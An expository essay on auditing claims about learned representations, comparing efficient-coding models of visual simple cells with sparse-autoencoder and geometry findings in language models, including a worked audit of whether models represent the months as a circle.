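| Length | Similar, after rescaling | Above 0.68 |
| Ratio of length to width | Similar | Above 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Very different | Below 0.001 |

A high p-value means that the test found no difference, and this test was lenient because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread between runs on different sets of pictures as the uncertainty of the ICA results. With 33 to 160 runs, the standard error of the average would have been about 6 to 13 times smaller. They chose the spread because pictures of a waterside and pictures of a wood gave clearly different filters, and nobody knows which mixture of scenes shaped the macaque's cortex.

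The mismatch in the last row is too large for the choice of pictures to explain. Simple cells cover a wide range of scales, but nearly all the ICA filters were close to the finest scale the pixel grid allows. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf suspected that the mismatch came from using still photographs, because a preliminary analysis of video gave many coarse filters, which were associated with fast movement.

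Van Hateren and van der Schaaf also found an artifact that could have been mistaken for a successful prediction. Their filters favoured horizontal and vertical orientations, as cells in some animals do slightly, but much of this preference came from the square pixel grid. When they rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred orientation from the pictures, the peaks at horizontal and vertical became only somewhat smaller. To isolate the pictures' contribution, they rotated all patches by 30 degrees and divided the resulting histogram of filter orientations by the one from random rotations. Small peaks remained at the rotated horizontal and vertical, perhaps because photographers hold their cameras level, which keeps horizons and tree trunks aligned with the frame.

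### Two numbers for the shape of a receptive field

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured the fields of macaque simple cells in two dimensions and found shapes that the models lacked. He showed each anaesthetised animal a rapid sequence of gratings and worked out from the responses which parts of the image excited or inhibited the cell. Of 107 measurements, he discarded 37 because the eyes might have moved. He described each remaining field by a Gabor function, a wave inside a bell-shaped window:

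h(x, y) = A exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, σₓ and σᵧ are the window's width and length, f is the frequency of the wave, and φ is its phase. The constant A sets the strength. Ringach's two shape numbers are

nₓ = σₓf and nᵧ = σᵧf

These two numbers give the size of the window in cycles of the wave. If one field is twice as large as another and its stripes are twice as wide, σₓ and σᵧ double while f halves, so both stay the same. Position, orientation and phase don't affect them either.

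If a field has φ = 0 and nₓ = 0.1, the cosine is still 0.81 at a distance of σₓ from the centre and 0.31 at twice that distance. Nearly the whole field then has one sign, and if nᵧ is also small, the field is a round blob. If nₓ is 0.5 instead, the cosine reaches −1 at a distance of σₓ, and the central stripe has strong flanks of the opposite sign.

The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve that began near the origin, where the blobs are. The ICA filters clustered farther out, with more stripes than most cells have. The sparse coding fields varied more but mostly had too many stripes as well, and neither method produced a significant number of blobs.

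How could ICA match the cells' bandwidths in 1998 and miss so many shapes in 2002? For a Gabor function, the bandwidth in octaves is approximately

log₂((nₓ + 0.187)/(nₓ − 0.187))

which is about 1.1 for nₓ = 0.5. Below nₓ = 0.187, the formula has no value, because the response to coarse patterns never falls to half its peak. A histogram of bandwidths therefore has no place for a blob-like cell. In early runs, van Hateren and van der Schaaf had also set aside the 30% of filters without an orientation. These covered only a few pixels and were probably artifacts of the grid, as they assumed, but a comparison that leaves out unoriented filters can't test whether ICA produces enough of them.

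The average bandwidths that Olshausen and Field reported in 1996 already suggested a difference, with 1.1 octaves for their model and 1.5 for simple cells. By the same formula, these correspond to nₓ values of about 0.51 and 0.39. But Ringach's numbers ignore scale, so they can't detect the mismatch in preferred frequency. An auditor should choose several measures before seeing the results, including some on which she expects the model to do badly.

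The shapes that efficient coding predicts depend on the preprocessing, the pictures and the algorithm, so Ringach thought it premature to reject the principle before anyone had explored these choices. His caution is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because someone can always try another combination.

### Repairs made after seeing the data

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, changed the form of sparseness. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows with the strength of each unit's activity. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every active unit:

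E = ½‖x − x̂‖² + θ × (number of active units)

where x̂ is the reconstructed patch. A unit with activity a can lower the first term by at most a²/2, so it is worth using only if |a| is greater than √(2θ). For θ = 0.31, the value they used, this threshold is about 0.79, and weaker activity disappears. Fewer units are then active for each patch, and each unit learns from a small, tightly selected set of patches. The network learned blobs, ordinary edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in a distribution close to Ringach's.

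Whether this counts as a successful prediction is debatable, because Rehn and Sommer chose θ to match the recorded shapes as closely as possible. In their favour, the older model still produced no blobs when they tuned it the same way. A single adjustable number also can't fit an arbitrary set of points, and their spot checks suggested that its exact value mattered little. But they also chose the new penalty knowing how the old one had failed. Testing the model on cells left out of the tuning would not solve this problem, because those cells would include blobs too.

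Another repair also works. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, trained 1,536 units that communicate by spikes, with learning rules that use only information available at each connection. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so at a low average firing rate only a few units respond to any image patch. The units' receptive fields covered the whole range of recorded shapes. Covering the range is a weaker result than matching how common each shape is, and the comparison included only the 116 of 250 recorded cells for which the Gabor fit had converged.

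Zylberberg and colleagues also mention work in which an ordinary penalty on total activity produced a similar variety of shapes, provided the model had at least four times as many units as pixels. The missing blobs may therefore have had as much to do with the number of units as with the form of sparseness. Since several fixes produce the same shapes, we can't tell from the shapes which fix, if any, describes the cortex.

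A repaired model can still gain support by correctly predicting something new. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted that inhibition between simple cells is stronger when their receptive fields overlap, and that the distribution of inhibition strengths is roughly lognormal. Nobody had measured that distribution, so they could not have tuned the model to it. The predictions are hard to test because inhibition from one simple cell to another passes through at least one other neuron.

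In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, Loxley (2013) built the Gabor shape into the model and learned only parameters such as size, frequency and orientation. Because the shape was assumed, the shape of an individual field is not evidence for the model, and only the distribution of the learned parameters can be meaningfully compared with simple cells. The learned sizes and frequencies covered many scales, unlike those of the 1998 filters, and Loxley reports that the model correctly predicts some properties of simple cells. But he could make the fields more selective for orientation or for frequency by changing the parameters' learning rates, so this model's results also depend on tunable settings.

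### How much orientation selectivity saves

Even a model that predicts the right shapes may be wrong about why the shapes are useful. Barlow's proposal implies that oriented filters should remove a worthwhile amount of redundancy. Eichhorn and colleagues measured the amount in bits per component, a component being one filter's output:

| | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by random filters that decorrelate the pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
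| Additional amount removed by PCA | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Additional amount removed by ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ICA's additional amount as a share of its total | 3.20% | 2.39% |

Earlier estimates of the gain ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%, so Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour images as the study with the largest estimate. They also used the kurtosis reported in that study to calculate that the gain could not have exceeded 15%.

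A second test measured the error in the rebuilt image when the number of bits was limited. PCA did better than ICA, needing up to one bit less per component for the same error. The oriented filters are a disadvantage by this measure because ICA's patterns are not perpendicular to each other, so rounding their strengths to save bits causes larger errors in the pixels.

They also used a surrogate to test ICA's assumption that its outputs are independent. They shuffled each filter's outputs separately across patches, which removes any dependence between filters, and then mixed the outputs at random. Mixtures of many independent quantities are nearly Gaussian, and the entropy of the shuffled mixtures was 0.001 bits below that of a Gaussian. For mixtures of the real outputs, it was 0.1 bits below. The outputs of ICA filters on photographs therefore still depend on one another.

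An optimiser returns the best solution it finds, even if that solution is barely better than the alternatives. So although ICA reliably returns oriented filters, efficiency can explain orientation in simple cells only if oriented filters are noticeably better than the alternatives. The small gain makes it unlikely that simple cells are oriented because this removes redundancy, at least in a linear code. Orientation could still help in other ways, such as making objects easier to recognise or saving energy. Rehn and Sommer found that their code needed almost ten times fewer spikes than the older sparse code to identify a patch, but both codes use oriented fields, so this saving does not measure the value of orientation.

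Researchers can test an SAE the same way by reporting how much worse a very different dictionary would do. Korznikov and colleagues compared learned decoders with frozen random ones and found that learning the decoder greatly improved reconstruction but only slightly improved probing accuracy.

### Kittens with goggles

If receptive fields reflect the statistics of what an animal sees, changing what it sees should change them predictably. Tanaka and colleagues raised kittens with goggles whose cylindrical lenses passed mainly one orientation. According to a review by Hunt and colleagues, the kittens' cortex then had three to six times the usual representation of that orientation. An earlier study, which used a different method, found that the cortical area devoted to the experienced orientation increased by only about 60%.

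Hunt and colleagues tested whether sparse coding predicts the results of this and five other kinds of abnormal rearing. They altered pairs of photographs to imitate what each eye would have seen, and trained three models: ICA, K-means and a product of experts (a model that combines many simple probability distributions). The figures for the model in this table come from the product of experts:

| Rearing | Effect in animals | Effect in the model |
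|---|---|---|
| One orientation for both eyes | More cells prefer it, and more respond to both eyes | The same |
| Horizontal for one eye, vertical for the other | Each eye's cells prefer its own orientation; in one study, cells responding to both eyes fell from 85% to 25–35% | The same preference, but units responding to one eye rose only from 17% to 31% |
| One eye covered | Almost no response to that eye (1 of 84 cells in one study) | No unit responds more to the covered eye |
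| Each eye covered in turn | 91% of cells respond to one eye in one study | 89% |
| One eye covered most of the time | Responses to both eyes largely recover, but depth vision stays poor | Substantial recovery with 10% normal input |
| Eyes pointing in different directions | Few cells respond to both eyes | Only 2% of units respond about equally to both |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because physiologists did not all classify cells in the same way, but the model predicted the direction of the change correctly in every condition. This is better evidence than a resemblance to normal cells, since a model could resemble normal cells for many reasons and still respond wrongly to altered input.

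The models also failed to match the animal data in some informative ways. When each eye saw a different orientation, the units changed less than the cells did. ICA recovered much less than the other two models after one eye had been covered most of the time, perhaps because it had half as many units to allocate. With striped input, the models lost most of their orientation selectivity unless 10% of the images were normal, although Tanaka's kittens saw no normal images because they wore their goggles whenever they could see.

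Hunt and colleagues suggest that the normal images may stand in for structure that exists in the cortex before the eyes open. There is good evidence for such structure. Newborn macaques and animals raised in the dark have some oriented cells, so visual experience can't be the only source of orientation selectivity. Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina, which share some statistics with natural images, may contribute to this selectivity. The goggle experiments therefore support the claim that experience adjusts the cells' preferences, but provide much less evidence about how orientation selectivity first arises.

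They also do not show how the adjustment happens. Suppose equal numbers of cells prefer each of six orientations, and then 80% of the cells preferring each of five orientations stop responding. The sixth orientation's share of the responsive cells rises from 17% to 50%, although no cell has changed its preference. A sparse coding model predicts the final distribution and may match it through a different process.

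The models agree so closely that the experiments can't distinguish between them. All three favour sparse outputs and receive whitened input, like the five algorithms that Saxe and colleagues tested on simulated goggles. Another kind of learning that tracks the statistics of its input might also have matched the experimental results. Hunt and colleagues designed a sparse-noise experiment that would test sparseness more directly. They predict that animals raised mainly with such noise will develop the same small, mostly unoriented receptive fields as the models, and that Gaussian noise will have a weaker effect. A method that uses only covariances would predict no difference between the two kinds of noise. Hunt and colleagues published their prediction before anyone had done the experiment, so they could not have adjusted the models to its outcome.

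### Change the training text and train again

An auditor can do the same to a language model by changing its training text and training new copies from scratch. She first writes down what should change, in which direction and, if possible, by how much. Then she trains several networks on the altered text and several on a control text with the same amount of unrelated material removed. The control is necessary because a network trained on less text may be worse at everything.

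She then analyses all the networks on the same *unaltered* text. If she trained the SAEs on activations from the altered text instead, a latent could disappear just because the relevant words were missing from that text. The text affects an SAE's results through both the network's training and the activations used to train the SAE, and only the first effect is of interest here.

Auto-interpretability scores and probe accuracy are both computed from the same activations, so a latent for Arabic script could do well on both merely by reflecting how Arabic clusters in text. If a network trained without Arabic yields an equally good latent, the two scores are not evidence that the original network learned anything from Arabic text.

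Removing all Arabic could make the vectors for its tokens similar simply because training treats all absent tokens in much the same way. A latent that responds to unfamiliar tokens could then look like a latent for Arabic. The auditor can avoid this by varying the amount of Arabic. It made up 0.13% of the original tokens, so she could also train networks with a tenth of that share and with ten times that share. If the latent reflects something the network uses to predict Arabic, switching it off should harm those predictions more in networks that learned more Arabic. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the latent is an artifact of the SAE's objective.

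Researchers have already trained networks on altered or contrasting text, but mostly for other purposes. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) did include a measurement from outside the networks, recordings of brain responses. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) comes closer to testing a predicted geometry, because it removes sentences that mention two months. Retraining could also test whether word co-occurrence explains hierarchical geometry. If it does, and "dog" and "animal" appear together less often while each stays as frequent as before, their vectors should lose some of the hierarchical arrangement.

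### Checkpoints and the cost of retraining

Testing checkpoints saved during training takes less compute, because the auditor doesn't have to train a new network. If a network uses a proposed mechanism to solve a task, the mechanism should be present by the time the network can do the task. If a method finds the mechanism before then, the method itself may be supplying it. Sutter and colleagues, using flexible alignment maps, found the algorithm before the network had learned the task.

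When a latent appears during training is weaker evidence than how it responds to a change in the corpus, because many things change together during training. The weights grow, the model learns rarer words, and its predictions improve on nearly every kind of text, so a latent may appear at the same time as an unrelated ability. Changing one part of the corpus and keeping the rest fixed removes many of these coincidences, but never all of them. Removing every sentence that contains a given word, for example, also removes the other words in those sentences.

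Retraining can require a lot of computation. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 160 million parameters and 300 billion training tokens, like the smaller Pythia models, needs about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. On a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this takes about eight days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take about a year, although in practice many processors would share the work.

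The auditor also needs several altered and several control networks, because two networks trained on the same text can differ by chance. With three of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three are labeled altered, so a perfect separation in the predicted direction gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and p can be as low as 0.014. Training many SAEs on one network doesn't help, because the network is the unit that received the altered text.

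Continuing to train a finished model on altered text would take much less compute than training a new one, but the model keeps most of what it learned before. Tanaka and colleagues met a similar difficulty with kittens, since goggles had less effect on older ones. If a feature survives a short period of further training, that is poor evidence that it doesn't depend on the text the auditor removed. As a compromise, she can start from an early checkpoint.

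### No recorded neuron to compare with

Researchers made choices in producing the recordings from simple cells, as Ringach's discarded measurements and the failed Gabor fits show. But they did not need a sparse coding model to decide what counts as a cell.

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model exactly, but those recordings don't supply the missing comparison. SAEs exist because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The claimed features are directions in the activations, and researchers need a method with its own objective to pick out a direction. A probe can provide a second direction, but that direction depends on the labels someone chose. If the two directions differ, researchers can't treat either one as the true feature and use it to correct the other.

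An auditor can instead compare the prediction with something she can measure without deciding what the features are, most usefully the network's output. If a latent supposedly represents Arabic script, she can predict in advance which texts the network will predict less well when that latent is altered, and by how much. In networks trained on board games, she can also use the position of the pieces. A successful prediction supports the claim that the network has learned the distinction and uses it. It can't show that one latent is the right unit of description, because a group of latents, or a different dictionary, might predict the same change in output.

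## A worked audit: do language models represent the months as a circle?

The claim that language models represent the months as a circle can be about a plot, the origin of the pattern in that plot, or how a model computes which month comes four months after October. The evidence for these three readings differs greatly.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* runs the language model Gemma 2 2B on twelve prompts of the form "The month of the year is April" and applies PCA to the activation vectors at the last token. In the resulting plot, the months form a ring in calendar order, with December next to January.

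In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found such a ring in GPT-2 small. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the cluster was active. They spotted the month cluster by eye, then scored all clusters by how hard they were to split into simpler parts. The month cluster ranked 28th under one way of combining the scores and 105th under another.

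The ring also depends on the prompt. When a model reads only the name of a month, May lies off the ring at every layer, presumably because "may" is also a verb. When the name follows "The month of the year is", this distortion fades from layer to layer. Word embeddings have a single vector for each word and can't use context, so *Symmetry* leaves May out when computing the components for its main plots.

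### What PCA contributes

If the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, PCA must return waves around the year. The two slowest waves place the months on a circle, as they did with the pixels on a ring.

A flat plot can make the circle look more important than it is. Suppose the similarity between two months halves with each month of distance, from 1 at no distance to 1/64 at half a year. The two waves with one cycle per year then hold only 44% of the variance around the mean, so a plot of these two shows a perfect circle but leaves out more than half of the variance. The two waves with two cycles per year hold another 22%. Adding one of them as a third dimension bends the ring up and down twice, into a saddle shape.

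PCA can't supply the calendar order, however. If all months were equally similar to one another, every direction among them would have the same variance, and PCA could return any of them. PCA doesn't close the ring either. If similarity depended on distance along a list from January to December, the plot would be an arch with those two months at its ends, like the open curve that historical years form. The closed ring therefore reflects a similarity between December and January that is already in the activations.

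### What chance contributes

Twelve items can be arranged in a ring in 11!/2 = 19,958,400 distinct orders, since the starting point and direction don't matter. A random arrangement of the months would therefore be in calendar order about once in 20 million tries.

Searching many plots raises this probability, but not by enough to matter. Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes for each of their 1,000 clusters. Even if all 4,000 plots had shown the twelve months in random order, the chance of finding the calendar order in any of them would have been about 0.0002. The seven weekdays, however, have only 360 circular orders, so about 11 of 4,000 plots with randomly ordered weekdays would show the correct order.

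In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) used shuffled labels to test a more detailed prediction. They compared the four leading components of word embeddings with waves of one and two cycles per year. The average cosine similarity per month was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the months. The shuffled value is well above zero, probably because the comparison rotates each plane to fit, which can partly align even mismatched months.

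These results rule out a random order, which few people would have proposed. Anything that makes neighbouring months similar could produce the ring, including the model's training text.

### What the text contributes

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces the ring to how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, it defines

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

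Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the two words appearing close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. If they occur together twice as often as expected, M is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The researchers computed this table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight.

Earlier work had shown that simple word embeddings, such as those of word2vec, approximately consist of the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. For the months, the entries in the table depend mainly on the calendar interval and fall off roughly exponentially. January and February, for example, are related about as strongly as November and December. The part of the table for the months is therefore nearly circulant, and the embeddings should be waves. In the limit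 of many evenly spaced points, the variance of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to

1 / (1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ describes how slowly the relation weakens with distance, on a scale where a year has length 2. Slow waves therefore come first.

The researchers estimated σ from the word counts, not the embeddings, so the embeddings could have contradicted the prediction. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched those in the embeddings, although the theory usually misses their overall scale. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. The geometry in Gemma matches the prediction too, but the proofs cover only word embeddings, so the theory doesn't imply that a language model will match.

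An editing experiment is a stronger test. The paper's abstract mentions removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the researchers instead edited the table of word statistics. They set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which erases any direct relation between them, and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months, apart from May, still formed a ring in the correct order. This result applies only to word embeddings, since nobody trained a language model on altered text.

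### Why the ring survives

The paper attributes this robustness to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words appear. "Ski" is more common near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Two winter months can have similar embeddings because they appear near many of the same words, even if they never occur together.

In the paper's model, each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

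P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g has its peak at zero and averages zero over the year. If the words occur independently once the time of year is known, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval between the two favourite times. If g is a cosine of height 0.6, for example, K is a cosine of height 0.18. Two words with the same favourite time then occur together 18% more often than independent words would, and words half a year apart 18% less often. The calendar symmetry follows from the model and needs no separate assumption.

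The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the relations between months affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to change the leading eigenvectors much.

To test this account, the researchers kept only the months and a few helper words, with the relations between months still erased. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. However, the researchers identified seasonal words by how closely their links to the months followed a yearly wave, which already uses the calendar order. Among 25,000 words, some might roughly follow a wave through any order of the months. An auditor could check this by shuffling the months, choosing ten helpers the same way and testing whether they recover the shuffled order. The full-vocabulary experiment avoids this problem because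 it involves no choice of helpers.

### Other symmetries

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the argument from cycles to other symmetry groups. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as shifting every month by the same number of places. They prove that if a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the word embeddings. Each pattern's size comes from the text. For the calendar shifts, the patterns are the waves already described.

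Their musical example has a richer symmetry. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same interval, and inverting it reflects the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones. In 371 Bach chorales, a table unchanged by both operations accounts for 82% of the variance in how the 24 major and minor chords occur together. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The leading plane of the embeddings contains the circle of fifths, a standard map of related keys, and the theory predicts each chord's position with an average cosine of 0.98.

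For stars and constellations, the group consists of all rotations of the sky. The theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns called spherical harmonics, and activations from Mistral Large 2 contain both. The finer patterns are useful evidence because researchers had reported only the sphere. Word embeddings from four observing guides show a weaker sphere, with a cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But Storan and colleagues picked these guides from 24 books because the word statistics in them already correlated with true positions in the sky, so a fair null would repeat that selection for each shuffle.

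These examples make it more plausible that the months' ring comes from a symmetry in the text. They also show that elegant geometry can arise without a special mechanism in the network, since the eigenvectors of a table of word counts can have it too.

### Does the model add months on the circle?

A circular representation would make calendar arithmetic convenient. To find the month four months after October, a model could rotate 120 degrees from October. Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with circular representations.

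Engels and colleagues tested language models on 144 prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 also represents the months as a ring in its activations, but it got only 10 right, and random guessing among the months would get 12 on average. A model can therefore have the ring and still be unable to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two successful models use the circle. They took the activations at the month's token, kept the top five principal components, and fitted a plane in which the months lay close to a circle. They then moved the activation to another month's point on that circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. At early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the new month's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did.

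The plane therefore carries enough information for later layers to identify the month named in the prompt. But a model could read the month from any plane in which the twelve months have separate positions, whatever their order, and then calculate the answer without using a circle. The experiment compared the plane with the whole layer, the top five components and the average activation, but not with another plane given an edit of matched size, so it can't show that the circular arrangement matters.

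Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the related model Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation and found that it adds ordinary numbers first. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The model's errors already suggest this. With the months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, it answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. If the model were rotating around a circle, passing from December to January would be no harder than any other step.

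The location of the ring also counts against rotation. Feucht and colleagues found the ring at the month's token across the layers, but the model combines the month and the number at the last token. The answer begins to appear there at layer 18, but no ring for it was reliably detectable before layers 22 to 25.

The most direct evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer-carrying part of the layer 18 activations from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. It never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers even though both mean September, and their position on a twelve-month circle would be the same. Copying in the other direction turned the result of 6 + 8 into February.

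They found the relevant parts with DAS, which can learn arbitrary outputs. But they trained it on each task separately, so the training did not teach it to turn month questions into sums. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. For intervals of up to a year, switching these off lowered accuracy on months from 81% to 37%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer lowered it only to 78%. The 28 neurons follow cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year.

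### Moving along the ring

The ring may still matter after the addition. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve, the model's predictions passed through neighbouring months in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made the predictions jump between non-neighbouring months.

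Part of this result follows from the construction. A curve through the monthly averages in calendar order passes each month's typical activation in turn, so the predictions are likely to change in the same order wherever the averages lie. A curve through the same averages in a shuffled order would be a useful control. The distances are more informative. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.89 with distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.53. This links the ring to how the model spreads probability over neighbouring months, but layer 28 is close to the output, after the addition is over.

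It is also uncertain whether points between the months mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Steering around the weekday ring at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, but at layer 2 the output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as one would expect if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then moved activations halfway to the next day, which changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance off the ring, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least,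 the weekday ring behaves like seven separate states. The study did not cover the months, which may differ.

### Verdicts

There is strong evidence that the months lie on a ring in calendar order within a few leading components. The evidence that the model represents the year as a continuous circle is much weaker. Storan and colleagues ran their label shuffle on word embeddings, so the same control is still missing for a language model's activations, and it should repeat the choice of layer and components for each shuffle. An auditor should also report how much of the variance lies in the ring. To test continuity, she could compare "late March" with phrases such as "rainy March".

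A language model learns about the calendar from text, so in a broad sense the arrangement must come from language statistics. The more informative claim is that pairwise co-occurrence is enough to produce the ring. The derivation and the edited table support this well for word embeddings, but the evidence for language models is still mostly a resemblance. The most important missing control is retraining. Randomising the later layers while keeping the trained embeddings would also show how much of the ring in those layers comes from the embeddings.

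An auditor could train networks on two altered versions of the text. In one, she would randomly swap month names in passages that mention only one month, which breaks their links to seasonal words. In the other, she would swap them only in passages that mention several months, which disrupts the explicit calendar order. If seasonal words sustain the ring, the first change should damage it more. Simply removing sentences with two months would be a poor test on its own, because the theory predicts that the ring would survive.

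The claim that the model computes with the circle fails for the addition task that Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama-3.1-8B. The interventions of Engels and colleagues support a weaker claim, that models read the month from a plane containing the ring. To test whether the calendar order in that plane matters, an auditor would need a second plane with the months on a circle in a shuffled order. Such a plane usually exists, because the twelve months' average vectors can span eleven dimensions, and a linear map from those dimensions can then place the months in any arrangement. If edits of the same size in both planes changed the answers equally well, the model would be using the identity of the month and not its place on the ring. Other models and tasks, such as counting backwards or finding the interval between two months, also remain untested.
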